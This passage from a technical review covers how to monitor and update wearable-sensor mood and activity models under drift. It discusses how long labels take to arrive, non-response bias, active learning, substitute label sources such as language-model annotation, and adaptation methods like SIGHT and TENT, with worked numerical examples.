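A delay of 160 steps means little for a service until the steps become dates. With 300 users who each answer one questionnaire a month, about 70 labels arrive a week. Zhang, Cai and colleagues give an approximate formula for the delay when monitoring uses only true labels:

labels needed = ln(1/δ) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)v), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

Δ is the distance between the new error and the alarm limit, v is the variance of one labelled result, δ is the false-alarm budget for the lower bound, and λ is a tuning constant between 0 and 1. The table shows the formula's results for a model with 15% error at release and an alarm limit of 22.5%, using a δ of 5% and the best λ for each row.

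| New error | Labels needed | Time at 70 labels a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | about 1,960 | 28 weeks |
| 30% | about 280 | 4 weeks |
| 40% | about 70 | 1 week |

These times are best cases, because the formula assumes that answers are independent, that the harmful change is present from the first monitored label, and that engineers tuned the monitor for a rise of exactly that size. If half the users do not reply, the times double.

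The software should treat each label as its own step, paired with some unlabelled cases from the same week. If it instead averages each week's 70 labels into a single step, the formula gives a delay of 46 weeks rather than four for a new error of 30%. The bound allows each step to take any value from 0 to 1, although an average of 70 results varies far less. Zhang, Cai and colleagues also extend their method to steps without labels, but those steps rely on the uncertainty method and its assumption. A team with weekly labels can avoid this by waiting for the labels to arrive.

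A long good record delays the alarm even more, because the monitor tracks the average error since it started. If a model's error is 15% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 20 weeks to pass the 20% that the engineers decided to tolerate. It reaches the alarm limit of 22.5% after 40 weeks at the higher error, and the alarm comes some time after that.

Engineers can avoid this by starting a new test with every label and raising an alarm when any of the tests does, as Podkopaev and Ramdas describe. This no longer guarantees that a false alarm will probably never happen, only that false alarms are on average at least 1/δ labels apart. To keep them two years apart at 70 labels a week, δ has to be about 1 in 7,300. The formula then gives roughly 820 labels, or 12 weeks, to detect a jump in error from 15% to 30%, however long the model had worked well before. *Sequential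 change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method and shows that the expected delay shrinks as the rise in error grows.

The 28-day window adds to the delay, because a change in behaviour takes four weeks to fill it and the model's errors may increase only gradually. The time people take to return questionnaires adds further delay. For services where a late alarm is worse than a false one, Schirmer and colleagues suggest accepting a weaker guarantee against false alarms to detect drift earlier.

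The choice of error measure affects the detection delay most. Where 10% of people have low mood, monitoring the overall error rate could miss a screener that had stopped flagging anybody. To know whether the screener still finds people with low mood, engineers have to track missed cases separately. Detecting a jump in the miss rate from 15% to 30% requires 280 labels from people with low mood. Only about seven of the 70 weekly labels come from this group, so collecting them would take 40 weeks, compared with four if all labels counted.

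## Obtaining new labels at low cost

With about 70 true labels a week, a monitor can take a month to detect even a doubling of a model's error. Developers cannot get labels sooner by paying annotators to label stored data, as they could within days for a photo classifier, because annotators cannot tell a wearer's mood from a wristband trace. Only the wearer knows how they felt, and they may not remember.

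A mood label therefore has to come from the person whose mood it is, at about the right time. Engineers must decide whether to ask for one before they see the rest of the day's data. If the person is busy, nobody else can answer for them, and no second annotator can check their answer. Activities are easier to label, because an experienced annotator can recognise a walk in an accelerometer trace.

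### How many people answer, and for how long

In *Understanding Longitudinal Ecological Momentary Assessment Completion*, Prochnow, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 246 American adults aged 18 to 29 for a year. Participants' phones prompted them with questions about once an hour, roughly 12 times a day, for four days every two weeks. They answered 77% of these prompts on average. The team admitted only people who had answered at least eight prompts a day in a trial period, paid them up to $1,260 each, and texted those who began answering less often. Even so, only 186 people remained after six months and 123 finished the year. A service that plans around the number of labels it gets in the first month could find that the number has halved by the twelfth, and a service with unpaid, unselected users would probably do worse.

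Response rates can also fall within weeks. In *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment*, 50 young people answered 87% of prompts in the first week and 74% in the fourth. The lowest rate comes from a depression trial, *Enhancing group lifestyle intervention for depression with ecological momentary assessment*. Its 15 participants received about 22 prompts a day for six weeks and answered 27%, and three never answered. The heavy schedule and the illness could each explain the low rate.

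People seem to keep answering for longer when the questions are shorter. *Feasibility and usability of microinteraction ecological momentary assessment using a smartwatch* cites a study by Ponnada and colleagues in which 81 young adults answered single questions on a watch for at least six months. They answered 80% of the prompts they received but only 67% of those scheduled, because a watch can't deliver prompts while it is switched off.

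### When the people who don't answer are different

Missed answers can bias monitoring as well as slow it, because people may skip questions for reasons related to their mood. Prochnow and colleagues found that the odds of answering the next prompt were 15% lower after a report of higher stress, which would reduce a 77% response rate to about 74%. The true effect may be larger, because the researchers could only use stress levels reported at earlier prompts. People also answered less often after a short night, while travelling, and at sports facilities, restaurants and shops.

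Two other studies found no link between missed prompts and symptoms. In *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age*, 169 people answered 65% of prompts on average, and neither anxiety nor depression predicted a person's response rate. *Relationships between the knee injury and osteoarthritis outcome score (KOOS)* found that missed prompts were unrelated to pain or negative mood in people with knee osteoarthritis. Both studies compared people with one another, so they could have overlooked people who answer as often as others but skip prompts on their own bad days. The osteoarthritis patients also answered 89% of prompts, which left few missed ones to analyse.

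Gaps in the data seem to carry information for some people. Schreynemackers and colleagues gave their models missing-data indicators, which contributed noticeably to predicting depressive symptoms in four patients. Another four of the original 15 patients had fewer than 90 valid days and got no model.

This example shows how non-response affects an error estimate. A service sends a questionnaire to 1,000 people, 200 of whom have low mood. The model is wrong about 40% of the people with low mood and 10% of the others. Of those with low mood, 40% answer, compared with 75% of the others.

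| | Low mood | Others | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People asked | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Model wrong | 80 | 80 | 160 (16.0%) |
| People who answer | 80 | 600 | 680 |
| Model wrong among those who answer | 32 | 60 | 92 (13.5%) |

The estimated error is 13.5% and the real one is 16%. If low mood doubles to 400 people and nothing else changes, the real error rises by six points to 22%, but the estimate rises by just over four, to 17.9%. A team that had set its tolerance at five points would not act. Sending ten times as many questionnaires would only produce the same wrong estimate with a smaller margin of error.

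One measure that helps is to track the error separately for people with and without low mood. Among those who answered, the model was wrong about 32 of 80 people with low mood (40%) and 60 of 600 without it (10%), which are the correct error rates for the two groups. This works as long as, within each group, people are equally likely to answer whether or not the model is right about them.

The other is to follow up some of the people who did not answer. In the example, the model is wrong about 68 of these 320 people, or 21%. If staff phone a random 50 of the 320 and find 11 errors, they can weight the error rates by group size (13.5% for the 68% who answered and 22% for the 32% who did not) to get an overall estimate of 16.2%. Some people will not answer the phone either, so the correction is seldom complete.

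### What people forget

Asking people later what they did produces more labels than asking at the time, but the labels are less precise. In *A Matter of Annotation* (Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven, 2023), 11 people wore a smartwatch and labelled their own activities for two weeks. They could press a button on the watch when an activity began and ended, or start a timer in the exercise app Strava. They also wrote a diary at the end of each day. In the second week, they could also use the diary to help them label a graph of that day's movement data.

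Labels made at the time were missing for 41% to 57% of activities, depending on the method and the week. Diary entries were missing for 4% in the first week and 8% in the second. This comparison favours the diary, because the team counted an activity as missing only if another method had recorded it, and the diary recorded the most activities. Diary times were also less accurate, since people rounded them to the nearest five or ten minutes. If somebody writes down a walk from 8:03 to 8:15 as 8:00 to 8:15, a fifth of the labelled minutes are wrong, though the same rounding would hardly matter for a two-hour bicycle ride.

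Once participants could see the graph, their labels agreed better with those made at the time. Models trained on the improved labels scored up to 8% higher on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 for a perfect model. However, six of the 11 participants were signal-processing researchers, who are used to reading such graphs. The graph would help much less with labelling mood, because a flat line could mean that someone was too low to get up or that they were watching a film.

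### Choosing what to ask about

The simplest way to collect a limited number of labels is to ask for them at random. The answers represent the population, apart from non-response, but many add little to training because few come from people with low mood. Active learning tries to get more useful labels by having software choose which examples a person should label. Most of the methods for behavioural data date from before 2025, and researchers mainly tested them by replaying recordings that were already labelled.

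**Asking where the model is uncertain.** The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no model is highest at a probability of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. An uncertain case near the boundary between two activities can teach a model more than its thousandth obvious example of sleep. The wearer may have forgotten it, though. The EMMA method of Esna Ashari and Ghasemzadeh (2019), in *Mindful Active Learning*, handles this by multiplying the entropy by the chance that the person still remembers:

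score = entropy × e^(−Δt/s)

Here Δt is the time since the activity and s is the strength of the person's memory. With s at 24 hours, a person has a 92% chance of remembering an activity from two hours ago and a 37% chance of remembering one from a full day ago. An activity from two hours ago with an entropy of 0.5 therefore scores 0.46, while one from a full day ago with an entropy of 1 scores 0.37. The software asks about the highest-scoring activity, retrains the model on the answer, recalculates every score, and repeats until the budget runs out.

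Esna Ashari and Ghasemzadeh tested EMMA on three public activity datasets, with a simulated person who answered wrongly whenever memory failed. With weak memory and a small labelling budget, EMMA was on average 13.5% more accurate than choosing questions by uncertainty alone. With the weakest memory on one dataset, accuracy rose from 44% with five labels to 63% with 60, then fell to 52.5% with 200 because wrong answers had accumulated. Real forgetting may affect accuracy differently, since people tend to misremember in consistent ways.

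Choosing which cases to label by model uncertainty helps little with today's mood models. Their predictions are uncertain for most people, so labelling the uncertain cases is little different from labelling at random. The method also fails after a concept shift that leaves the model confident and wrong, because it never selects those cases for labelling.

**Asking about typical cases.** A new user's data can reveal their main patterns before anybody has labelled them. SelfAct, which Arrotta, Civitarese and colleagues (2023), in *SelfAct*, built for recognising activities on phones, works in five steps:

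1. Engineers pretrain a network on unlabelled movement data from many people.
2. The new user's phone collects data for a while and asks nothing.
3. Software runs these data through the network and groups similar stretches into clusters, without deciding in advance how many there should be.
4. The software matches each new stretch to its nearest cluster. It asks "what are you doing?" only if adding the stretch would reduce the average distance between the cluster's members, which means that it is a typical example.
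5. The phone retrains the network on the answers.

On recordings from nine people, SelfAct reached an F1 of 0.973 with 369 questions per person. A conventional network trained on about 25,000 labelled examples from the other participants reached 0.879. On a second dataset, SelfAct scored 0.929 with 143 questions, and the conventional network scored 0.948.

SelfAct learned from the test person's own labels and the conventional network did not, so its advantage on the first dataset may come mostly from personal data rather than from its choice of questions. Arrotta and colleagues did not check this by asking 369 randomly chosen questions. They also acknowledge that the number of questions is high for everyday use. Each question was about a few seconds of walking, sitting or cycling, and few people would answer hundreds of them.

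**Choosing when to ask.** A question produces a label only if someone answers it. In *Active Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Stress Monitoring in Everyday Settings*, Tazarv, Labbaf and colleagues (2023) trained software to decide when to ask students about stress. A watch measured the student's pulse for two minutes every 15 minutes, and after each reading the software either sent a question or did not. It used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action in the current situation and picks the action with the highest estimate.

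The software decided whether to ask a question based on the stress model's output, the time since the last question, the hour of the day, and how often this student answered at that hour. For each reading, Tazarv and colleagues defined the reward using p, the product of three numbers between 0 and 1. The first is close to 1 when the model is uncertain, the second when enough time has passed since the last question, and the third when the student usually answers at that hour. The reward is 2p for asking and 1 − p for not asking. Asking has the higher immediate reward when p exceeds one third, but later rewards count too, so the software can wait for a better moment. About 5% of the time it asked at random, so that it could learn about situations it would otherwise avoid.

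In a replay of one student's recorded data, this policy needed up to 88% fewer questions than random selection to reach the same performance, and up to 32% fewer than a version that considered only uncertainty. The two learned policies needed the same number of labels, but the one that used context asked fewer questions because a larger share of them were answered.

These results are for the student with the most labels, though the team reports similar trends for others. A replay also can't show how someone would have responded to a question that was never sent. The reward formula doesn't measure whether stress detection improves, and the team did not compare the learned policy with a simple rule using the same three conditions. The share of stressful moments detected rose from 23% with no personal labels to 44% with 600, but collecting 600 answers at the system's rate of five or six questions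 a day would take more than three months.

A later version decided in real time when to prompt students. Aqajari, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Performance and User Engagement in Everyday Stress Monitoring*, describe a two-stage study of 54 students, with a limit of seven prompts a day, and report an 11% improvement in stress detection over the offline method. A trial that randomly assigned some students to the learned policy and others to random prompts over the same weeks would be better evidence that the timing caused the improvement.

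More recent work suggests that simple triggers provide much of the benefit. Prochnow and colleagues found that the odds of an answer were 3.4 times as high when the phone's screen was already on. Someone who answers 60% of prompts with the screen off would then answer about 84% with it on. *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* (Bouchan, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) studied 626 adults in four European countries. It compared prompts sent at random times with prompts that a wristband triggered after 20 minutes of sitting or five minutes of walking or running. The odds of answering were 21% lower for the random prompts.

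Asking for labels when people are likely to respond produces more answers, but from a narrower range of situations. A service that asks only when the screen is on will collect many labels for phone use and almost none for activities like playing football.

### A test of random against targeted labels

Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) tested a model that identifies household devices, such as smart speakers, cameras and plugs, from the pattern of their internet traffic. Their study, *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, covered a longer period than any of these studies of people. They trained the model on three months of data from 21 device types in a laboratory, then followed the devices for two years, during which software updates changed the traffic. At the end of each week they labelled some of the new traffic, retrained the model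 on everything labelled so far, and tested it on the following week.

They also built a drift detector that flags a piece of traffic if any measurement, such as packet size, falls outside the usual range for the device type the model predicted. Azizi and colleagues compared the obvious approach, labelling whatever the detector flags, with several alternatives.

| How they chose the labels | Share of traffic labelled | Average F1 |
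| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic flagged by the detector | 2.66% | 0.917 |
| Random traffic, as much as the detector flagged each week | 10.15% | 0.965 |
| Random traffic | 0.1% | 0.897 |
| Traffic with the lowest model confidence | 0.1% | 0.885 |
| Lowest confidence, with at least one label for each predicted type | 0.123% | 0.891 |
| Random traffic, with more labels in weeks of greater drift | 0.083% | 0.893 |

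Random labels did clearly better in the top two rows, but that approach used almost four times as many labels. The detector, when retrained only on its own picks, flagged less and less traffic each week. The comparison at 0.1% is fairer because both approaches used the same number of labels. There, random labels beat low-confidence ones by 0.012, a small gap but about three times the variation between repeated random draws. Azizi and colleagues did not compare the detector's picks with an equal number of random labels.

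The detector's picks fell short for one smart speaker because they came from only some of its several new traffic patterns, while random labels covered the rest. In one week of July and August 2022, the speaker's F1 dropped from 0.938 to 0.446, and it was only 0.389 after retraining on the flagged traffic. The detector was more useful for deciding how many labels to buy. Scaling the number of random labels to the amount of drift saved 17% of the budget for a loss of less than 0.004.

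The mechanism should also apply to people. A detector finds only the kinds of change it can measure, and a model retrained only on those will not learn the others. In a mood screener, for example, a detector that measures only sleep would send questions to students with new night jobs but not to those whose social lives had changed.

The size of the advantage may not carry over to people. The laboratory devices could always be identified, and every label was certain. Devices of the same type also behave alike, so 33 labels a week, or about one and a half per device type, helped a lot. People may skip questions on bad days, so even randomly chosen questions do not produce a random sample of answers. Some states are also rare. Stressful moments made up only 3% to 21% of the labels from six students in the study by Tazarv and colleagues, which is partly why random selection did so badly there.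 For a mood model, it is sensible to start by choosing most questions at random and testing whether targeting the rest works better. Sending more questions when drift appears is also riskier with people, since extra prompts may cause some of them to stop answering.

### Why monitoring needs random labels

Labels for estimating error should come from a random sample, even if another selection method works better for training. A model can learn from unrepresentative examples, but estimating its average error rate requires a sample that represents the whole population.

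Suppose a model is uncertain about a quarter of its users and wrong about 40% of them. It is wrong about 8% of the rest, so its overall error is 16%. If engineers collect labels only from the uncertain users, they will estimate the error at 40%. If a change in routines then raises the error among the other users from 8% to 20%, the overall error rises to 25%, but the estimate stays at 40% and the monitor raises no alarm. The prediction-powered correction has the same weakness.

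Engineers can use targeted labels to monitor accuracy if they record the probability with which the software chose each case and weight each answer by the inverse of that probability. With 1,000 users, the software might ask half of the 250 whose predictions are uncertain and a tenth of the other 750. If it found 50 errors among the first 125 answers and six among the other 75, the raw error rate would be 28%. Counting each uncertain case twice and each confident case ten times gives (100 + 60) / 1,000, which is the correct 16%. In this example, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 200 random answers.

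The weighting fails if some cases have no chance of being selected, and it becomes very noisy if their chance is tiny. Under the policy of Tazarv and colleagues, most questions about cases where the model is confident would come from the 5% of choices made at random. Each of those answers would have a weight of about 20, so a few of them could determine the estimate.

Keeping two separate sets of questions is simpler. A service with 70 labels a week could use 50 for random monitoring and 20 for targeted training. Detecting a jump in error from 15% to 30% would then take nearly six weeks instead of four. After the monitor has used a random label, engineers can add it to the training data for the next version.

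### Substitutes for asking people

Some labels can come from sources other than human labelling. Each source has its own errors, and the only dependable way to measure them is to compare the source's labels with true labels for a random sample, including cases where the source reports nothing.

**Calendars and app events.** A calendar entry can label a lecture, a shift or a train journey, and an exercise app can label a run. These sources give start and end times without relying on memory, but they record only what somebody planned or chose to log. Strava missed about half of the activities in the study by Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven, and four of the 11 participants used it irregularly or not at all because of privacy concerns. Engineers can check calendar labels by asking a random sample of users whether they attended an event, and asking others what they were doing when their calendar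 was empty. Phone location can reveal some errors without asking the user, such as a scheduled lecture during which the student was at home. Calendars can't label mood, although they may explain why sleep or travel changed.

A second sensor can label data from the first. Arrotta and colleagues cite systems that label movement data automatically with a microphone, or with step counts and GPS. For example, a fast-moving phone whose owner takes no steps is probably in a vehicle. The step-and-GPS rule can't distinguish sitting from standing, because neither involves steps or travel, and its developers had tested it on only one user. A second sensor is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first, which rules out labels such as the watch's own stress score in *AdaptStress*. Engineers can also check a sensor by having a few volunteers wear a more accurate device for a week.

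**Clinical records.** Diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital admissions can label episodes of illness that last weeks or months. They can't label individual days, because the recorded date is usually that of the appointment and the illness began earlier. Their main defect is that a person without a record may still be ill. For example, the screener described earlier flags 80 of 100 people with low mood and 90 of 900 without. Suppose only 40% of the people with low mood have seen a doctor about it, and the screener flags them as often as the others. Only 32 of its 170 flags would then match a record, so its precision would appear to be 19% when it is actually 47%. To measure this error, clinicians would need to interview a random sample of people without a diagnosis, as well as some with one. Prescriptions need a further check, because doctors also prescribe antidepressants for pain and anxiety.

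**Labels written by language models.** Software can turn an hour of sensor data into a sentence, such as "7:10 to 7:40, left home, 4,500 steps, heart rate 150", and a language model can label it "running". *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 132 papers, lists annotation as one of the main uses of large language models in the field. These labels are cheap, and engineers can produce them for old data, which they can't do with self-reports. The content of the summary limits how accurate the labels can be. Dhekane and Ploetz's text-summary method did much better on some smart-home datasets than on others.

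A language model given only a summary of the sensor data has no more evidence about mood than the deployed model has. It may interpret that evidence better, but it will give the same label to two students with identical summaries and different moods, so it can't reveal a concept shift. Adding context to the summary can help. For example, if the summary mentions that a student has started a night job, the language model could reasonably stop treating daytime sleep as a sign of low mood. But somebody has to supply that fact, and asking for it takes about as long as asking how the student feels.

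Engineers should check language-model labels against a random sample of true labels, separately for each activity or state, because high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on rare ones. Agreement between two language models is weak evidence that a label is correct, since both are given the same summary and may make the same mistake. A new version of the language model may label the same data differently, which is a form of instrument change. Engineers should therefore keep the version and instructions fixed, or relabel a common set of data whenever either changes. The deployed model can also supply labels, but these contain its own mistakes.

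Language models can also help decide which examples to keep. In *LLM-Guided Exemplar Selection for Few-Shot Wearable-Sensor Human Activity Recognition*, Ronando and Inoue (2025) gave a language model the average sensor readings for six activities. The model estimated which readings matter for each activity, which activities are easy to confuse, and which need more examples. For instance, it assigned about 1.2 times the standard number of examples to walking and climbing stairs and 0.8 times to sitting and lying. Ronando and Inoue combined these estimates with statistical measures of how representative each example was. An activity recognition model trained on the selected examples reached an F1 of 0.888 on laboratory recordings, higher than with random selection or two standard methods.

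Their method chooses among examples that already have labels, so it does not by itself reduce the number of questions. The same judgements could, however, help a system decide what to ask. If a language model predicts that climbing stairs is easy to confuse with walking, the system can ask more questions about those two activities and fewer about sleep.

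## Updating a model without new labels

A service that receives 70 true labels a week also records sensor data from every user continuously, so many researchers have tried to update models from the unlabelled data alone. Their methods change different parts of the system, but each works only if some part of the relation between sensor data and labels has stayed the same. Unlabelled data cannot in general reveal a change in that relation, known as concept shift, so engineers have to check for one using other evidence, such as a known firmware update or a few answers from users.

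| Method | What it changes | What has to hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-person normalisation | The scale of the inputs | A person's usual level and range carry no information about the state |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | The features that a network computes from its inputs | Each label is about as common in the new data as in the old |
| Pseudo-label training | Some or all of the network's weights | The model's confident answers are mostly right, and its errors follow no pattern |
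| Test-time adaptation | Usually the network's normalisation layers | Each batch of new data contains a fair mix of labels |
| Continual learning with prototypes | A stored average example of each label | The software matches new examples to the right labels |

### Rescaling each person's data

Per-person normalisation, which Xu and colleagues applied to the GLOBEM students' features, subtracts the person's own median from each value and divides the result by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. The method needs no training. Recomputing the median and percentiles after a change of watch also corrects any error that changes all readings by the same proportion. If the new watch counts 20% fewer steps, the median and both percentiles also fall by 20%, so the scaled values stay the same.

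Like a rolling baseline, though, the method can hide the condition itself, because it also removes a steady 20% drop in walking caused by depression. It therefore works much better for states that come and go within the period used to calculate the median, such as stress on a particular afternoon, than for a depression that lasts for months.

### Making old and new data look alike

Unsupervised domain adaptation retrains a network on labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and a classifier at the end turns the features into a label. Retraining pushes the features of old and new data towards the same distribution, so that a classifier fitted to the old labels can work on the new data.

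One way is to penalise the distance between the two sets. Ganitidis (2025), in *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection*, did this for a model that detects the disease from recorded coughs:

loss = error on old labelled data + w × MMD²

MMD² = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The function k measures how similar two examples are, from close to 0 when their features are very different to 1 when they are identical. If the average similarity is 0.8 between old examples, 0.8 between new examples, and only 0.3 between old and new ones, MMD² is 1.0. If training raises the similarity between old and new examples to 0.75 and the other two averages stay at 0.8, MMD² falls to 0.1.

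The other common way is adversarial. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell from the features whether an example is old or new, and the feature layers train to make it fail:

loss for the feature layers = error on old labelled data − λ × error of the discriminator

Meegahapola, Hassoune and Gatica-Perez (2024), in *M3BAT*, applied this to mood, social context and energy use, moving models between countries or between positions on the body. They found that some inputs shift more than others. Between Italy and India, for example, activity and screen data barely differed, but Wi-Fi and step data differed a lot. *M3BAT* therefore uses separate network branches for inputs with high, moderate and low shift. Across 14 pairs of old and new settings, its largest AUROC gain over a model with no adaptation was 12%, compared with 8% for the standard adversarial method.

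Both methods go wrong when the condition becomes more or less common. The mood screener described earlier flags 17% of people when 10% have low mood and 24% when 20% do. If alignment made the features of the old and new data match perfectly, the classifier would receive the same distribution of features and flag 17% both times. The service would then miss the rise in low mood that it exists to find. Meegahapola and colleagues designed their method for covariate shift and expect it to handle label shift only partly.

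### Training on the model's own answers

Pseudo-label training retrains a model on its own confident answers as if they were true labels. Suppose the model's highest probability, p(ŷ), exceeds a threshold such as 0.9 for m of the new examples. The loss is then

loss = −(1/m) Σ log p(ŷ)

and training lowers it by making the model surer of the answers it already gave. In activity recognition, an example is usually a window, a few seconds of movement data. If the model is confident about 600 of 1,000 windows and right about 540 of those, the 540 can teach it how this particular user walks or climbs stairs.

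If the other 60 errors are scattered, the correct labels mostly outweigh them. But if the user has started to push a pram, which keeps the wrists still, and the model confidently labels this as standing, every example of pram-pushing gets the same wrong label, and each round of training reinforces the mistake. CoTTA, one of the methods tested on sensor data in *CRoP* (Kaur, Gump and colleagues, 2024), slows this. A second copy of the model, the teacher, supplies the pseudo-labels. At each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards those of the model in training, and CoTTA restores a few randomly chosen weights in the model in training to their original values.

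### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation makes its changes while the model is running. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each internal value h:

h′ = γ × (h − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of h in the training data, and γ and β are learned weights. The simplest method, AdaBN, recomputes μ and σ from the new data, so it normalises h inside the network much as per-person normalisation does the inputs. *REFIT* (Tang, 2026) reports that this step alone makes a model much more robust to corrupted inputs.

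TENT, a method from 2021, also adjusts γ and β so as to lower the entropy of the model's predictions:

entropy = −Σ p log p

A prediction split 60–40 between two activities has an entropy of 0.67, and one split 90–10 has an entropy of 0.33. Lowering entropy makes the model more decisive, which helps if its leading answer is usually right. But a model that gives the same answer to every window with complete certainty also has the lowest possible entropy. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes how errors build up over long periods until a model gives only a few answers whatever the input, which is known as model collapse. The paper also proposes a remedy, discussed below.

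### A method that uses the persistence of activities

Someone who was sitting ten seconds ago is probably still sitting. Zhou, Xie and Jie (2026), in *Temporal Structure Matters for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation in Wearable Human Activity Recognition*, built a method called SIGHT on this fact. It leaves the network's weights alone and corrects its answers, using a prototype for each activity, a typical set of features that it first takes from the classifier's weights. For each new window, the software

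1. runs the network to get features and a first answer;
2. works out which features to expect if the previous activity has continued, by averaging the prototypes with the previous answer as weights;
3. computes a surprise score, 1 − exp(−d²), where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the expected and the observed features;
4. finds the prototypes that lie in the direction in which the features moved, and favours activities that have been common lately;
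5. mixes the previous answer with the result of step 4, giving step 4 a weight equal to the surprise, and multiplies this mixture by the network's first answer;
6. moves each prototype slightly towards the new features, in proportion to the probability of that activity, then pulls it 1% of the way back to its starting point.

Suppose the last answer was 90% sitting, and the network now gives 50% standing and 40% sitting. If the features have hardly moved (d = 0.1), the surprise is 0.01 and the corrected answer is still over 90% sitting. If they have moved a long way (d = 1), the surprise is 0.63. In that case, if the network gives 70% walking before correction and the features have moved mainly towards the walking prototype, the corrected answer is about 86% walking.

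Zhou and colleagues tested SIGHT on two public datasets recorded in everyday life. In HARTH, 31 people wore accelerometers on the thigh and lower back. In CAPTURE-24, 151 people each wore one on the wrist for about a day. The team trained each model on one person's data and ran it on another's in chronological order, for six pairs of people per dataset. The table gives the average F1 over activities, the computing time per window and the extra memory. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for HARTH.

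| Method | F1, HARTH | F1, CAPTURE-24 | Time (ms) | Memory (KB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 0.669 | 0.414 | 0.6 / 1.9 | 0 |
| SIGHT | 0.767 | 0.488 | 1.1 / 2.4 | 80 / 64 |
| OATTA (learns which activity tends to follow which) | 0.711 | 0.446 | 0.9 / 2.2 | under 1 |
| TENT | 0.685 | 0.413 | 3.9 / 9.7 | about 820 |
| COA-HAR (retrains on pseudo-labels and altered copies of the data) | 0.472 | 0.318 | 10 / 75 | 3,990 / 6,670 |
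| ACCUP (regroups each batch into clusters) | 0.237 | 0.184 | 9 / 98 | about 1,650 |

SIGHT beat all eight adaptation methods in the comparison and probably needs little enough computation to run on a watch, although Zhou and colleagues timed it on an ordinary processor and did not measure battery use. Four of the other eight methods did worse than no adaptation on HARTH, and seven did worse on CAPTURE-24. The team attributes this to batches that contain only one or two activities, which leave little for ACCUP's clustering to compare. COA-HAR's results support this explanation, as its score on HARTH rose from 0.472 to 0.633 when the team shuffled the windows.

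The same shuffling test suggests that persistence explains only part of SIGHT's gain. With the windows in random order, SIGHT could not use persistence but still scored 0.751 on HARTH, so about five-sixths of its gain there came from something else, such as the moving prototypes. On CAPTURE-24, about half the gain disappeared. The starting model was also weak because it was trained on a single person, and one trained on hundreds of people would probably gain less. CAPTURE-24 has about a day of data per wearer, so the test provides little evidence about what happens over months.

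### Learning new activities without losing old ones

Continual learning means updating a model repeatedly while keeping what it learned before. Neural networks are bad at this, because training on new examples overwrites weights that the old ones relied on. Adaimi and Thomaz (2022), in *Lifelong Adaptive Machine Learning for Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition Using Prototypical Networks*, measured the problem with an early system called LAPNet-HAR. It stores one prototype per activity and gives each new window the label of the nearest. When n new windows of an activity arrive after c earlier ones, the prototype becomes

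new prototype = (c × old prototype + sum of the new features) / (c + n)

If a prototype averages 100 earlier windows, 20 new ones move it a sixth of the way towards their average. A new activity gets its own prototype. The network's features change as it trains, so the stored prototypes go out of date. LAPNet-HAR therefore keeps up to six example windows per activity, mixes them into every round of training, and uses them to refresh the prototypes. An extra term in the loss pushes the features of different activities apart.

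Adaimi and Thomaz defined forgetting as the share of a model's best earlier F1 that it has lost on the activities it learned first. They fed five public datasets to the system in small batches. A network trained only on the new data forgot about 60% on three datasets and over 70% on the other two. LAPNet-HAR forgot 18% to 19% on its two best datasets and 51% on Opportunity, which includes similar gestures such as opening two different doors. Every new window in these tests came with a true label, so a deployed system that used its own guesses to assign windows to prototypes would presumably forget more.

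A model can also forget when it learns from a person in one setting and then has to work for the same person in another. Kaur and colleagues showed this for a model that recognises hand gestures from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. They fine-tuned it for three people with labelled data from one room and body orientation, then tested it in another setting. They report that accuracy rose by an average of 27 points in the first setting and fell by 25 in the second, though the accuracies they list for each person average to a rise of 26 and a fall of 21.

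CRoP, their remedy, starts with the same fine-tuning but adds a penalty that drives unimportant weights towards zero. It removes as many of these as it can without losing much accuracy in the known setting, puts the general model's weights in their place, and fine-tunes again if necessary. In a detailed run on the same gesture task, the general model had an accuracy of 78% in the unseen setting. Plain fine-tuning lowered this by 20 points and CRoP lowered it by 17, to 61%, so people in that setting would still have been much better off with the general model.

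### A week in bed

Suppose a man's watch has an activity model that adapts to him without labels. One input is a movement index, which is about 5 when he lies still, 20 when he sits and 70 when he walks. Over an ordinary day, the index has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 20. The model subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and classifies results below −1 as lying, above 1 as walking and in between as sitting. Lying gives −1.25, sitting −0.5 and walking 2, so the model classifies all three correctly.

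He then gets flu and spends seven days in bed, where the index has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. Every night the software updates its stored mean and standard deviation, giving 80% weight to the old values and 20% to those from the past day. After five nights the stored mean is 13.9 and the standard deviation 9.2. Lying still now gives a standardised value of −0.96, which the model classifies as sitting. After seven nights, sitting gives 1.2, so on his first day back at his desk the model classifies his sitting as walking.

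If the software updates only these two figures, all three answers recover after two ordinary days. The errors can last longer if it also retrains the network every week on the network's own confident answers. By the time it retrains, the network has labelled about 44 hours in bed, over two days, as "sitting". The network also uses inputs such as wrist angle and heart rate, so retraining teaches it that a level wrist and a resting pulse mean sitting. Its weights stay changed after the mean and standard deviation have recovered, so it may then classify a night's sleep as sitting.

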